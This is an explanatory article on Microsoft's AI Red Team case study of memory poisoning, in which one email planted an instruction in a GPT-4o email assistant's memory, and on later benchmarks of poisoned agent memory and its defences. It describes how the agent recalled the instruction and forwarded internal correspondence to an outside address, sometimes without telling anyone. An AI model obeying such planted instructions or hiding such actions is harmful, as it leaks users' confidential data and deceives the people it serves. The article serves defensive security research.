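# Microsoft's case study of memory poisoning in an AI email assistant

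## Agent memory, prompt injection and memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets malicious content into the memory that an AI agent carries from one task to the next, which changes what the agent does later. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions such as sending email. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a catalogue of the ways agents fail that includes a memory poisoning attack as an example. Bryan, Severi and colleagues sent an AI email assistant a single message containing an instruction. The assistant saved the instruction and later forwarded internal correspondence to an outsider.

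### The parts of an email agent

An email agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and continues it but keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), the paper from which most descriptions of agent memory take their terms, calls language models stateless for this reason. Ordinary software around the model provides the agent's information about its user and its ability to act.

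That software puts a system prompt at the start of the model's input, containing the developer's standing instructions, such as whose assistant the model is, how to treat incoming mail and which tools are available. The tools are functions for tasks such as reading mail, sending it and checking a calendar. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the required details, such as a recipient and a message body, and the software carries out the call. In many designs, the model also uses tools for memory, with one to write notes to a store and another to search it.

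Suppose a colleague emails to ask when a project review will take place. The software combines the system prompt and the email into one text and sends it to the model. The model writes a request to search memory, and the software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The software calls the model again with the longer text, and the model requests the calendar entry, reads it and writes a call to the tool that sends the reply. Unless the developer has added an approval step, nobody checks the reply before it is sent.

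The agent's short-term memory is the growing text of that exchange, and it is limited to one conversation. LangChain, whose software Microsoft used for its test assistant, distinguishes it from long-term memory, which an agent can recall in any later conversation. "Persistent memory" here means long-term memory. An agent can write to it while handling a message, or a separate background process can extract what seems worth keeping from conversations. Microsoft's assistant decided for itself what to save.

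### Facts, events and procedures

Designers usually sort an agent's long-term memory into three kinds borrowed from the psychology of human memory. Semantic memory holds facts, such as the name of the user's manager or a preference for morning meetings. Episodic memory holds past events, such as how the agent handled a similar request last month. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things, such as how to ride a bicycle. An agent's procedural memory is spread across the model's weights, the agent's code and its prompt.

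LangChain's co-founder Harrison Chase uses an email agent much like Microsoft's to teach semantic, episodic and procedural memory in the online course *Long-Term Agentic Memory with LangGraph*. The agent sorts incoming mail into messages to ignore, answer or bring to the user's attention. Its semantic memory is a searchable store where it saves facts about the user. Its episodic memory consists of examples of how the user likes mail sorted, and its procedural memory is a system prompt that changes in response to feedback.

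Nothing in the model enforces these labels. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises the 2023 framework for distinguishing facts from events without giving them different rules for updating or forgetting. The lack of enforcement also matters for security. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* rates writing to procedural memory as significantly riskier than writing to semantic or episodic memory, because a bad procedure can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. That ranking holds only if semantic memory contains nothing but facts. In Microsoft's experiment, the assistant stored the planted instruction, a rule about what to do with certain emails, in semantic memory and still followed it.

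Stored text has no effect until it reaches the model, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a store for passages relevant to the request and adds them to what the model reads. The search usually compares meanings rather than exact words. To do this, the software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The store can be a company wiki that the agent only reads or, as in Microsoft's assistant, the agent's own memory.

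### Why a model can obey an email

The system prompt, the user's request, the incoming email and the recalled memories all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies two resulting weaknesses. The sequence has no structural division between instructions and data, so the model can follow a sentence in an email that looks like an instruction. The model also cannot reliably tell which source a given passage came from.

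Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such fix. A model has no separate channels for instructions and data, and only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

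Indirect prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in outside content that a model reads and follows. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may act on that line as though the recruiter had written it. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to send it text, and anyone who knows an email agent's address can do that. Microsoft uses the term interchangeably with cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA.

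Injected instructions do not always succeed. Developers train models to prioritise real instructions over text that only resembles them, and they mark outside text as data. David C believes these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so they can make an attack less likely but will probably never eliminate the vulnerability the way parameterised queries did for SQL injection.

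### Where memory poisoning begins

Bryan and colleagues define memory poisoning as adding content, especially malicious instructions, to a system's memory, where the agent will process it each time it is recalled. In their sample scenario, an attacker uses a crafted prompt to store an instruction in an agent's memory to send the attacker a copy of anything the user asks it to email. The agent recalls and follows this instruction each time it uses its email function.

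Memory poisoning can have longer-lasting effects than a plain prompt injection. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose authors include three members of the 2025 team, describes a hypothetical email that falsely presents forwarding invoices to a certain address as the user's wish. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may save the wish as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the model's context.

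Yang and colleagues also put this formally. They divide an agent's life into sessions, one task each, and describe session *t* with two operations:

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = U(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the user's request and *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory from the previous session. The search ρ selects the memories *c*ₜ that the model reads with the request. After the session, the update U turns its full record τₜ, including everything the tools returned, into the new memory *M*ₜ. The attacker controls one tool result in one session. If the agent obeys it but U saves none of it, the attack ends with the session. The content can affect a later session only if U saves it, perhaps reworded, and ρ then selects it.

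Indirect prompt injection is a way to get instructions to an agent through outside content, while memory poisoning is a lasting change to what the agent has stored. The attack in Microsoft's email case study was both. Either can also occur alone, since an injection may do all its damage in one session, and an attacker can poison memory without hiding text in outside content. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, allows for direct as well as indirect prompt injection. In February 2026, Microsoft's list of methods included links that fill in a prompt when the user clicks them and tricking users into pasting a prompt themselves.

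Targeted knowledge base poisoning affects a different store, the collection of job-specific documents that many agents can consult, often through RAG. An attacker may be able to corrupt that collection. Bryan and colleagues describe an agent that helps with performance reviews and draws on feedback from coworkers. Loose permissions let an employee add glowing entries about their own work, and the agent then produces a more favorable review. The attacker only has to add false data, and doesn't need to include instructions or get the agent to save anything.

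These definitions are harder to separate when a document in a searchable store contains an instruction that the agent reads again at every relevant search. The document is part of a knowledge base, it persists like a memory, and the model follows it as it would any injected text. Bryan and colleagues use this case as their sample scenario for XPIA. An attacker adds a document to a RAG store with an order to send all documents to an outside address, and each retrieval adds that step to the agent's work. They do not explain why they classify this as XPIA rather than knowledge base poisoning, although their knowledge base scenario mentions that the employee might add jailbreak instructions, which are text meant to break a model's guardrails.

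Persistence is not enough to distinguish memory poisoning from prompt injection. Dash and colleagues say that an injection must be in the model's input every time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. But the attacker in the RAG scenario also acts only once, and a poisoned memory must also be in the model's input whenever it takes effect, because the model has no memory of its own.

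A better test is who wrote the text into the store. LangChain's *LangMem SDK for agent long-term memory* separates agent memory from standard RAG partly because an agent gains its memories through interaction, while someone loads a RAG store beforehand. Bryan and colleagues similarly note that their email assistant, unlike a traditional RAG system, chose when to store and when to retrieve. MITRE also separates the two, and its *RAG Poisoning* covers documents that an attacker places where a system will index them, whether they contain false information or instructions. By this test, the malicious document is knowledge base poisoning that delivers an indirect prompt injection. It becomes memory poisoning if the agent reads the document and copies the instruction into its own memory, because deleting the document then no longer removes the instruction.

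The test is unclear about software that automatically saves every conversation to a searchable archive. The text comes from the agent's interactions, but the agent doesn't decide to save it. Yang and colleagues' update U is broad enough to cover this case, and it seems right to count the archive as memory, since the agent's own activity produced the record.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of failures

Pete Bryan led the work on the taxonomy and Giorgio Severi led the case study on memory. Microsoft says the Red Team built the taxonomy by cataloguing failures from its tests of the company's own agents, having research, security and product groups across Microsoft vet the result, and interviewing outside practitioners building agents and agent frameworks. The team also reviewed code and threat models, which are structured accounts of how someone might attack a system. The white paper does not give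 the number of interviews or systems tested, and it describes the taxonomy as not exhaustive. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls this first version "largely forward-looking".

The taxonomy classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example when an attacker alters the system's purpose. A safety failure concerns the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society, for example by giving one group of users worse service. A novel failure is unique to agents, while an existing failure also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents. The white paper's overview has 27 entries.

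| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 entries, such as organizational knowledge loss | 6 entries, such as agent impersonation |
| Existing | 7 entries, such as hallucinations | 10 entries, including memory poisoning, targeted knowledge base poisoning and XPIA |

Memory poisoning counts as a security failure because an outsider changes what the system does and may obtain confidential data through it. It counts as an existing type of failure because a few AI systems had memory before agents became common. Later evidence supports classifying it as existing. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant product recommendations in the memory of AI assistants, mostly behind buttons offering to summarise a web page. Their success rate varied by assistant and over time, but none of the attempts depended on the assistant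 having tools for taking actions.

Bryan and colleagues expect memory poisoning to be worse in agents for two reasons. Memory is central to most agent designs, which makes the attack more likely, and agents act with more autonomy, which makes it more damaging. They base this on reasoning about design and give no measured rates. The point about autonomy is more persuasive. A person can decline bad advice from a poisoned chat assistant, but an agent with an email tool can carry out a planted order by itself. Bryan and colleagues call this kind of harm agent action abuse. The agent keeps its original purpose but also serves the attacker's, so it still answers the user's mail while sending copies elsewhere.

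## The experiment on the email assistant

Microsoft included the case study to show how the taxonomy applies to a common feature of agents. The team counted how often the assistant forwarded mail to an outsider after receiving one poisoned email. The test set had only 30 emails, and the main results seem to come from ten of them.

### The assistant and its test emails

Bryan and colleagues built the assistant with LangChain and LangGraph, a companion framework for arranging model calls and tools into a workflow. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout. The assistant had tools to read and write semantic, episodic and procedural memory, which it searched using RAG. It could respond to an incoming email, ignore it or notify the user about it. During setup, the team gave it one example email for each action.

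Ten of the test emails called for a response, ten called for a notification and ten were to be ignored. The ten that called for a response all concerned internal code and APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate. The planted instruction directed the assistant to forward sensitive correspondence on these subjects to an address outside the company. The poisoned email arrived before all the others.

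The white paper does not mention *Long-Term Agentic Memory with LangGraph*, the course with the similar email agent. But in Microsoft's printed example, a harmless question about API documentation surrounds the planted instruction, and the same question appears in ankitmalik84's *Email Assistant with Semantic + Episodic + Procedural Memory*, a programmer's copy of the course's code.

The course code suggests how Microsoft's assistant may have handled details that the white paper leaves out. In the code, one model call sorts each email, and the program stops if the email doesn't need a response. Otherwise, it continues to a second stage, where the model can use semantic memory and a tool for sending email. The tool is a stand-in that returns a confirmation without sending anything.

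Bryan and colleagues do not say whether their assistant sent real mail or used a stand-in tool. The difference would have little effect on the model's decision, because the model would receive a similar confirmation either way. But a test with a stand-in tool would not show whether any filters a company applies to outgoing mail would have stopped the messages.

### One case from start to finish

The attack begins with an email that looks like a colleague's routine question about API documentation but contains the instruction in its body. While handling the email, the assistant calls its memory tool and saves the instruction in semantic memory without human approval.

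The course code may explain why the model would save a request from an email. The memory tool's description instructs the model to use it when the user explicitly asks the model to remember something or change its behaviour. The code also places each incoming email inside a message labelled as the user's, so a stranger's request can look like the user's own. Microsoft's testbed may have worked differently, since the white paper does not include this part of its code.

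Later, another person sends a harmless email asking for an update on a code project. The assistant decides to respond and searches its memory for relevant entries. Because the planted instruction concerns code, the search returns it, and the software adds it to the model's input alongside the question. The model answers the sender and also forwards the correspondence to the outside address. The poisoned email itself plays no part at this stage.

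Once the poisoned email has arrived, the chance that a later email leads to a forward is a product of three probabilities:

P(forward) = P(saved) × P(recalled, if saved) × P(obeyed, if recalled)

The formula, which Bryan and colleagues do not use themselves, helps interpret their results because their two test phases differed mainly in how often the assistant recalled the instruction.

### Results before and after the prompt change

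In the baseline phase, the attack succeeded in 4 of 10 cases, meaning that the assistant retrieved the planted instruction and forwarded project correspondence to the outsider. The ten cases were presumably the ten emails that called for a response, although the white paper does not say so directly.

Bryan and colleagues attribute all six failures to the assistant responding without checking its memory. By their account, none occurred because the assistant had failed to save the instruction, or had read it and declined to follow it. In the formula's terms, the assistant recalled the instruction in four of ten attempts and obeyed it each time.

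In the second phase, the team changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to consult its memory before and after every email. The printed version tells it to search before responding to any email, "especially when dealing with our code infrastructure". The assistant then checked its memory before every response, and it forwarded the incoming email more than 80% of the time.

The white paper does not give the exact count or explain the cases that still failed, if there were any. In any such case, the assistant would have run the search, so either the search missed the planted instruction or the model read it and did not act on it.

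A developer could easily make the same prompt change for good reasons, because an assistant that sometimes fails to search its memory will miss things its user has told it. Bryan and colleagues describe the skipped searches as a gap in the assistant's procedure. Closing that gap made the memory more useful to both the user and the attacker.

In some cases, the assistant's reply mentioned that it had forwarded the message, so the reply's recipient could have raised the alarm. In others, the assistant replied normally and then forwarded the thread without mentioning it. The white paper doesn't report how many cases there were of each kind, so its success rates measure how often information went to the outsider, but not how often someone would have noticed.

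Bryan and colleagues also report that the assistant still processed unrelated emails correctly, with no noticeable side effects from the poisoned memory. If that holds in general, a user could not expect to discover the poisoning by noticing that the assistant's other work had become worse.

However, the test for side effects was weak. Every email that called for a response was about code and APIs, so the unrelated emails must have been among those to ignore or to bring to the user's attention. The experiment therefore does not show how the assistant would have answered an unrelated question, such as one about a holiday rota, while the planted instruction was in its memory. If the assistant was built like the one in the course, the emails that needed no response never reached the stage that used semantic memory, so they were unlikely to reveal a side effect.

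### The uncertainty in ten cases

Ten cases give only a rough estimate of how often the attack would succeed in the long run. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate.

The textbook formula for such an interval works badly with small samples. For 9 successes in 10 it gives an upper limit of about 109%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated AI evaluations and found that even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single success rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

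[ *p* + *z*²/2*N* ± (*z*/2*N*) √(4*Np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²) ] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *N* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the baseline result, *p* is 0.4 and *N* is 10. The numerator is then 0.592 ± 0.359 and the denominator is 1.384, which gives an interval of about 17% to 69% for the attack's success rate.

The interval for the second phase depends on the number of runs, which is missing. If the team ran the ten emails once, "over 80%" means at least 9 of 10. More runs would give a narrower interval, as the last two rows show.

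| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Second phase, if 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Second phase, if 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Second phase, if 25 of 30 | 83% | 66% to 93% |

The prompt change could have had an effect even though the baseline interval overlaps with each of the possible intervals for the second phase. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation for comparing two small samples. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, results of 4 of 10 and 9 of 10 give a probability of about 99% that the true rate was higher in the second phase. The size of the increase is much less certain. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from about 8 to 75 percentage points.

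These calculations treat the ten cases as independent, which they probably were not. All ten emails dealt with the same subject, and if each phase was a single run, they also relied on one saved copy of the planted instruction. If the assistant had not saved it, or had saved a garbled version, every case in that phase could have failed together. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how often an assistant would save such an instruction. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, methods that ignored this kind of grouping, including Wilson's, did not achieve the right coverage, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

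The two phases may also have used the same ten emails. If so, comparing the results email by email would be more informative than comparing totals, but the white paper does not include individual results.

### Evidence that recall made the difference

Bryan and colleagues attribute the rise from 40% to over 80% to the assistant checking its memory more often. The two percentages alone are weak support for this, both because there were few cases and because the printed prompt for the second phase encourages the assistant to check its memory and also to update it when it finds new information relevant to the user's work.

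Extra writing to memory could have affected the result. The baseline assistant had apparently saved the instruction already, so extra writing could have done little to make that first save more likely. But an assistant that updates its memory more often might save the instruction again in different words, or record the forwarding as part of how the user's mail is handled. Either could make a later search more likely to return the instruction, or the model more likely to obey it. A test that changed only the line about searching would have separated the effect of searching from the effect of writing.

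The wording of the planted instruction may also have differed between the phases, which could explain some of the increase. Bryan and colleagues tried more than one wording and do not state which one produced each percentage.

The results within the baseline phase are better evidence, because all ten cases used the same system prompt, so a change of prompt cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed. The assistant retrieved the planted instruction in the four cases that succeeded and did not check its memory in the six that failed. If retrieval and forwarding were unrelated, four retrievals and four forwards would fall on the same four emails only once in 210 times, the number of ways to choose four emails from ten.

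The assistant's design also supports this explanation. When the assistant skipped the search, the outsider's address was not in the model's input, so the model could not send anything to it. A search is also a tool call, which the software can log, so the team could check whether one had taken place without guessing at the model's reasoning.

The white paper describes this pattern but does not publish the logs for the ten cases. The evidence that recall was necessary is also stronger than the evidence for how often it was enough. The model followed the instruction all four times it retrieved the memory, but by the Wilson formula, four cases are compatible with a true rate as low as about 51%. The second phase adds some evidence that recall was usually enough, since the assistant forwarded most emails once it was checking its memory every time.

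### A testbed built for the purpose

The experiment covers one model in one assistant, which the team built for the test. Another model might be less likely to follow a remembered instruction to email an outsider, and another assistant might require approval before sending the email. Bryan and colleagues link the attack's success to design choices. Their assistant decided on its own what to remember, and nothing checked the meaning of a memory when the assistant stored or recalled it.

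The conditions also favoured the attack in less obvious ways. The poisoned email came first and only 30 emails followed, so a search had few other memories to return instead of the planted instruction, whereas a real assistant might have thousands. The poisoned email, as printed in the case study, also has a sender's address at the user's own company. An outsider would have to forge such an address or take over a colleague's account, unless the assistant trusted strangers just as readily, which the experiment did not test.

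Pete Bryan told the journalist Robert Lemos, for *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), that techniques like memory poisoning "are relatively simple to conduct". The experiment supports this for an unprotected assistant, since one ordinary-looking email was enough. Bryan also said such techniques can significantly increase attack success rates overall. The case study does not test that claim, because it does not compare the attack with the same attack on an assistant without memory.

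The team chose the outsider's address arbitrarily, and the assistant had no other reason to write to it, so such a comparison is not needed to show that the poisoned email caused the forwards. Even one forward would have shown that the attack can work. The percentages are much weaker evidence of how often it would work against a product that people use. Microsoft has since reported that its Red Team saw memory poisoning "at high frequency" during a year of tests on deployed agents, but it did not publish success rates for those tests.

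## Why a stored instruction outlasts the email

Deleting the poisoned email would not have stopped Microsoft's assistant from forwarding mail, because the assistant was working from its own copy of the instruction. That copy can do harm only if the assistant stores it, recalls it while handling a later email, and acts on it.

### One success at storage, many chances afterwards

The three-part formula for a forwarded email multiplies the probabilities of storage, recall and action. Bryan and colleagues' explanation of their results implies that these were roughly 1 × 0.4 × 1 at baseline and 1 × 1 × more than 0.8 after the prompt change. The 1s are inferences from the team's account of the failures.

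The instruction only has to be stored once, and every relevant email after that gives the assistant another chance to recall it and act on it. Even an assistant that usually fails to do so would probably leak something before long. Suppose the instruction has been stored, and each later email leads to a forward with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one forward in *n* emails is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At the baseline rate of 0.4, that is 92% after five emails and over 99% after ten.

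Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured storage, recall and action separately in 486 test cases. Their agent read the attacker's text in one session. They discarded the conversation, kept the agent's files and memory, and gave the agent an ordinary request in a new session. The attack succeeded if the agent adopted a false fact, made a skewed choice or took an altered action, depending on the attacker's aim. Averaged over five models, the agent stored the text in 77.4% of attempts, recalled 86.3% of what it had stored, and acted on 64.6% of what it recalled. The overall success rate was 41.9%.

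The attack failed at different stages in models with similar overall success rates. In shopping tasks, GLM-5.1 stored the text only 37% of the time but acted on it whenever it was recalled, for an overall rate of 35%. Llama-3.1-8B stored it 96% of the time and acted on 40% of what it recalled, for an overall rate of 28%. In 79% of recall failures, the cause was that the agent never ran a search. Bryan and colleagues blamed the same omission for all six of their baseline failures, so the problem was not limited to one testbed.

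Whether an agent recalls a planted memory and acts on it also depends on the subject of the later request. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user to change how an agent used its tools. Across six models, a separate program for retrieving memories selected the planted one for 94% to 98% of requests on a related subject and 13% to 18% of unrelated requests. Once the memory was in the model's input, it influenced the agent's behaviour in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. Microsoft's test therefore favoured the attacker, because the planted instruction and all ten emails that called for a response concerned code and APIs.

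Storage varied much more between models. When the model controlled its own memory tool, Pulipaka and colleagues' most effective attack got these memories stored 97% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 6.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other assistants may therefore not store memories as reliably as the one in Microsoft's experiment, where storage was nearly certain.

### How recalled text gains trust

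An email arrives with a sender's name and address, and software can mark it as outside content, but a memory may contain only a sentence. If the model that writes the memory records "a correspondent asked for this" as "the user wants this", a later model cannot detect that the request came from outside.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow. The model saves this as the user's own workflow, and in a later task the agent appears to be following the user's habits. Provenance is the record of where an item came from, and "laundering" means making the item seem to come from a respectable source.

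Xu and colleagues measured this by counting how often a saved memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, the rate was 96% to 100% for the models they tested. These were small open models, and the prompt asked them for helpful memories but didn't ask them to track sources, so the rate could be lower in a more careful system.

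Laundering, in which a memory makes outside content look like the user's, was common even where the attack mostly failed. Of the memories written by the model Qwen2.5-3B, 99% did this, but only 8% led to the unauthorised high-risk action the attacker wanted. When the agent kept the raw text instead, the attack succeeded every time. Rewriting the text therefore made the attack succeed much less often, but it also made the content that remained look more legitimate.

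*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that checking a memory's wording later cannot recover a source that an earlier step discarded. Bryan and colleagues list loss of data provenance as a separate failure in their taxonomy, but their example concerns classified data passing between agents. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) applies the idea of lost provenance to memory, and adds that users are less alert by the time a planted memory takes effect.

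Microsoft's assistant may have treated the emailed request as the user's own before saving anything to memory, so losing the record of where the request came from may not fully explain why the assistant obeyed it.

### Searching on request or loading at the start

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, compares two agents that recall memories differently. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, reads its memory when the model calls a search tool. Hermes, from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B.

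The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases. In each, the agent reads malicious content during an ordinary task, and a judge model checks whether the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, has entered memory. The agent then receives a related request in a new session, and the judge model checks whether the agent's response reflects the instruction.

| Agent | Stored the instruction | Influenced a later session, if stored |
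|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.4% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

The right-hand column combines recall and action. Recall should be nearly certain in Hermes, so 64.7% is roughly the rate at which it acted on what it recalled. If OpenClaw was equally likely to act on a recalled entry, it must have recalled only about a quarter of its entries. But Hermes may have been more likely to act, because it puts its memories where the developer's instructions normally go. That placement guarantees that the model reads them and could also give them extra authority.

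Like Microsoft's prompt change, the comparison supports the idea that more reliable recall makes poisoning more effective. But it doesn't isolate the effect of recall, because Hermes also saves memories more readily. The recall method also doesn't explain the differences within OpenClaw. OpenClaw stored one type of command 68% of the time, but those entries influenced only 14% of later sessions. It stored plainer commands less often, 18% of the time, but those entries influenced 44% of later sessions.

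For email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the malicious content in a block labelled as untrusted instead of having it fetch the content with a tool, so the rates for a working email agent could differ.

### Five memory systems compared

MemoryDojo, the November 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests memory more closely with 155 task sequences. The main tests ran the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with five different memory systems. The planted text appeared once, in a tool result during the first task. Depending on the application, the attacker wanted the model to send a particular email, transfer $10, recommend a certain hotel or send a direct message on Slack.

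The table covers the 93 sequences that stayed within one application, using attack text that the researchers had not tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Recalled, share of later tasks | Acted on, if recalled | Acted on, share of later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
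| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |

The recall column includes sequences in which the system never stored the planted text. This matters most for Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session and often dropped the instruction. Dividing its recall rate by its storage rate suggests that Mem0 recalled the text in over 90% of later tasks once it had stored it. Graphiti stored almost everything, but its searches could miss the planted text because they return facts about relationships between things. In one banking run, the search results left out the planted text even though Graphiti had saved it word for word.

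The agent in MemoryDojo acted on at most about a quarter of recalls, whereas Microsoft's assistant acted on all four in its baseline phase. Many of MemoryDojo's later tasks had little to do with the attacker's aim, and retrieving even a fragment of the instruction counts as recall in the benchmark. The newer model may also have been more resistant.

The results also show a limit of the calculation for repeated emails, which treated each email's risk as independent. If every later task with Letta had carried an independent 15.3% risk, about 65% of its sequences would have included at least one later attack, but only 16.7% did. In those sequences, the attack must have recurred in most of the later tasks, while the other sequences had no later attacks. Letta keeps some "core" memories permanently in the model's input, so an instruction stored there can influence every task.

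Microsoft's assistant had few memories besides the planted one. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of other memories with 31 sequences that mixed applications, first with an empty memory and then with a history of about 48 harmless conversations. The history hardly changed how often the planted instructions were stored, but all five systems recalled them less often. In Memora, recall fell from 74% to 44% of later tasks, and the share in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim fell from 8.4% to 5.3%. In Letta, recall fell from 56% to 8%, and the later attacks stopped.

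Even at a lower rate per task, attacks can add up over a run. With the history in place, 45% of Memora's runs included at least one later attack. Time alone did not reliably remove the danger, since planted instructions survived through 100 sessions in Trojan Hippo Bench, another test of poisoned memory.

A planted instruction can spread to other memory entries. An agent that obeys it may save a record of having done so, and the memory system may rewrite older, harmless entries to include it. In the single-application tests, 18% to 40% of the tasks that recalled poisoned entries, depending on the system, recalled at least one of these new or rewritten entries. The benchmark leaves recalled memories out of the record it saves after each task, so these entries were not simply copies of recalled text. Deleting the original entry would leave them in place, and Yang and colleagues suggest that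 several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

Bryan and colleagues noticed no side effects on unrelated emails. MemoryDojo's results partly match this, since poisoning had little effect on whether the agent completed its ordinary tasks. But each MemoryDojo sequence also ended with a question about the old conversations, and poisoning made the answers less accurate with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0. The effect was not significant with Letta or Memora. Microsoft's test checked how the assistant processed emails, so it could easily have missed that poisoning made the assistant worse at recalling older information.

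### Commands and false facts

The phrase "a persistent form of prompt injection" fits the attack in Microsoft's case study because the stored item was a command. Xie and colleagues compare such attacks to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves malicious code on a website, for instance in a comment, and later visitors' browsers run it.

The description fits less well when the stored item is a false statement. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network document stating that re-entering Wi-Fi credentials at a certain address is standard procedure. The document contains no instruction to do or remember anything, but the agent saves the statement because it looks useful, and may later direct the user to the attacker's site. If prompt injection means hiding an instruction in outside content, this is memory poisoning without prompt injection.

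The difference between explicit and inconspicuous attacks matters for detection. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection defences on both groups. Explicit attacks contained recognisable commands or repeated the malicious content to make it seem important. Inconspicuous attacks used false facts, invented records of past successes and tasks designed to teach the agent a bad procedure.

| Defence, as supplied | Explicit attacks caught | Inconspicuous attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
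|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

Retraining on memory poisoning examples did not solve the problem. PIGuard then caught explicit and inconspicuous attacks at almost the same rate, but it caught fewer than half of each. After adaptation, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its detector, caught fewer of the explicit attacks and no more of the inconspicuous ones than before.

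False facts were harder to detect but not always more effective. OpenClaw stored them in only 8% of cases, and Hermes in 65%. Once Hermes had stored them, they influenced 42% of later sessions, compared with 86% for explicit commands. In contrast, Xie and colleagues found that attacks meant to change an agent's beliefs succeeded 73.6% of the time overall, compared with 35.5% for attacks meant to change its actions.

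The conflict may arise because Dash and colleagues classify attacks by what the malicious text looks like, whereas Xie and colleagues classify them by what the attacker wants to happen later. An attacker can use an explicit command to make an agent save a false fact. Repeating that fact in a later answer is also easier for the agent than misusing a tool.

Recording each memory's source would only partly help against false facts. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that labels each memory by the channel it came through, but stresses that the label does not measure truth. Some web pages are accurate, and trusted users can make mistakes.

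### Evidence from deployed systems

Microsoft's June 2026 update to the taxonomy reported that its Red Team often saw memory poisoning and cross-domain prompt injection, frequently together. Injection through outside content remained the team's most reliable way into a system, and one success was enough to plant an instruction that the agent carried into later sessions. These findings support the 2025 team's expectation that memory poisoning would matter in practice, but they describe what skilled testers could do and don't measure how often criminals try it.

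Pulipaka and colleagues give figures for consumer products, but only for how often the memory was stored. They tested three public assistants by hand, each with 25 attacks that had already worked in their experiments. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the intended memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because the researchers chose attacks that had worked, these figures show that the problem exists outside the laboratory but not how common it is.

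Microsoft's update also added session context contamination, which is easy to confuse with memory poisoning. Early in a session, an attacker introduces information that biases the agent's later steps without any single step triggering a safety control. The attack can work entirely within the current conversation, so the agent need not save anything to long-term memory. Ending the session would normally remove the information, whereas a poisoned memory would carry over into later sessions.

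Even an agent with no long-term memory can lose track of where an instruction came from during a long session. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes how this merges outside text and the user's words into one account. An instruction can therefore remain in the summary after the original passage is gone.

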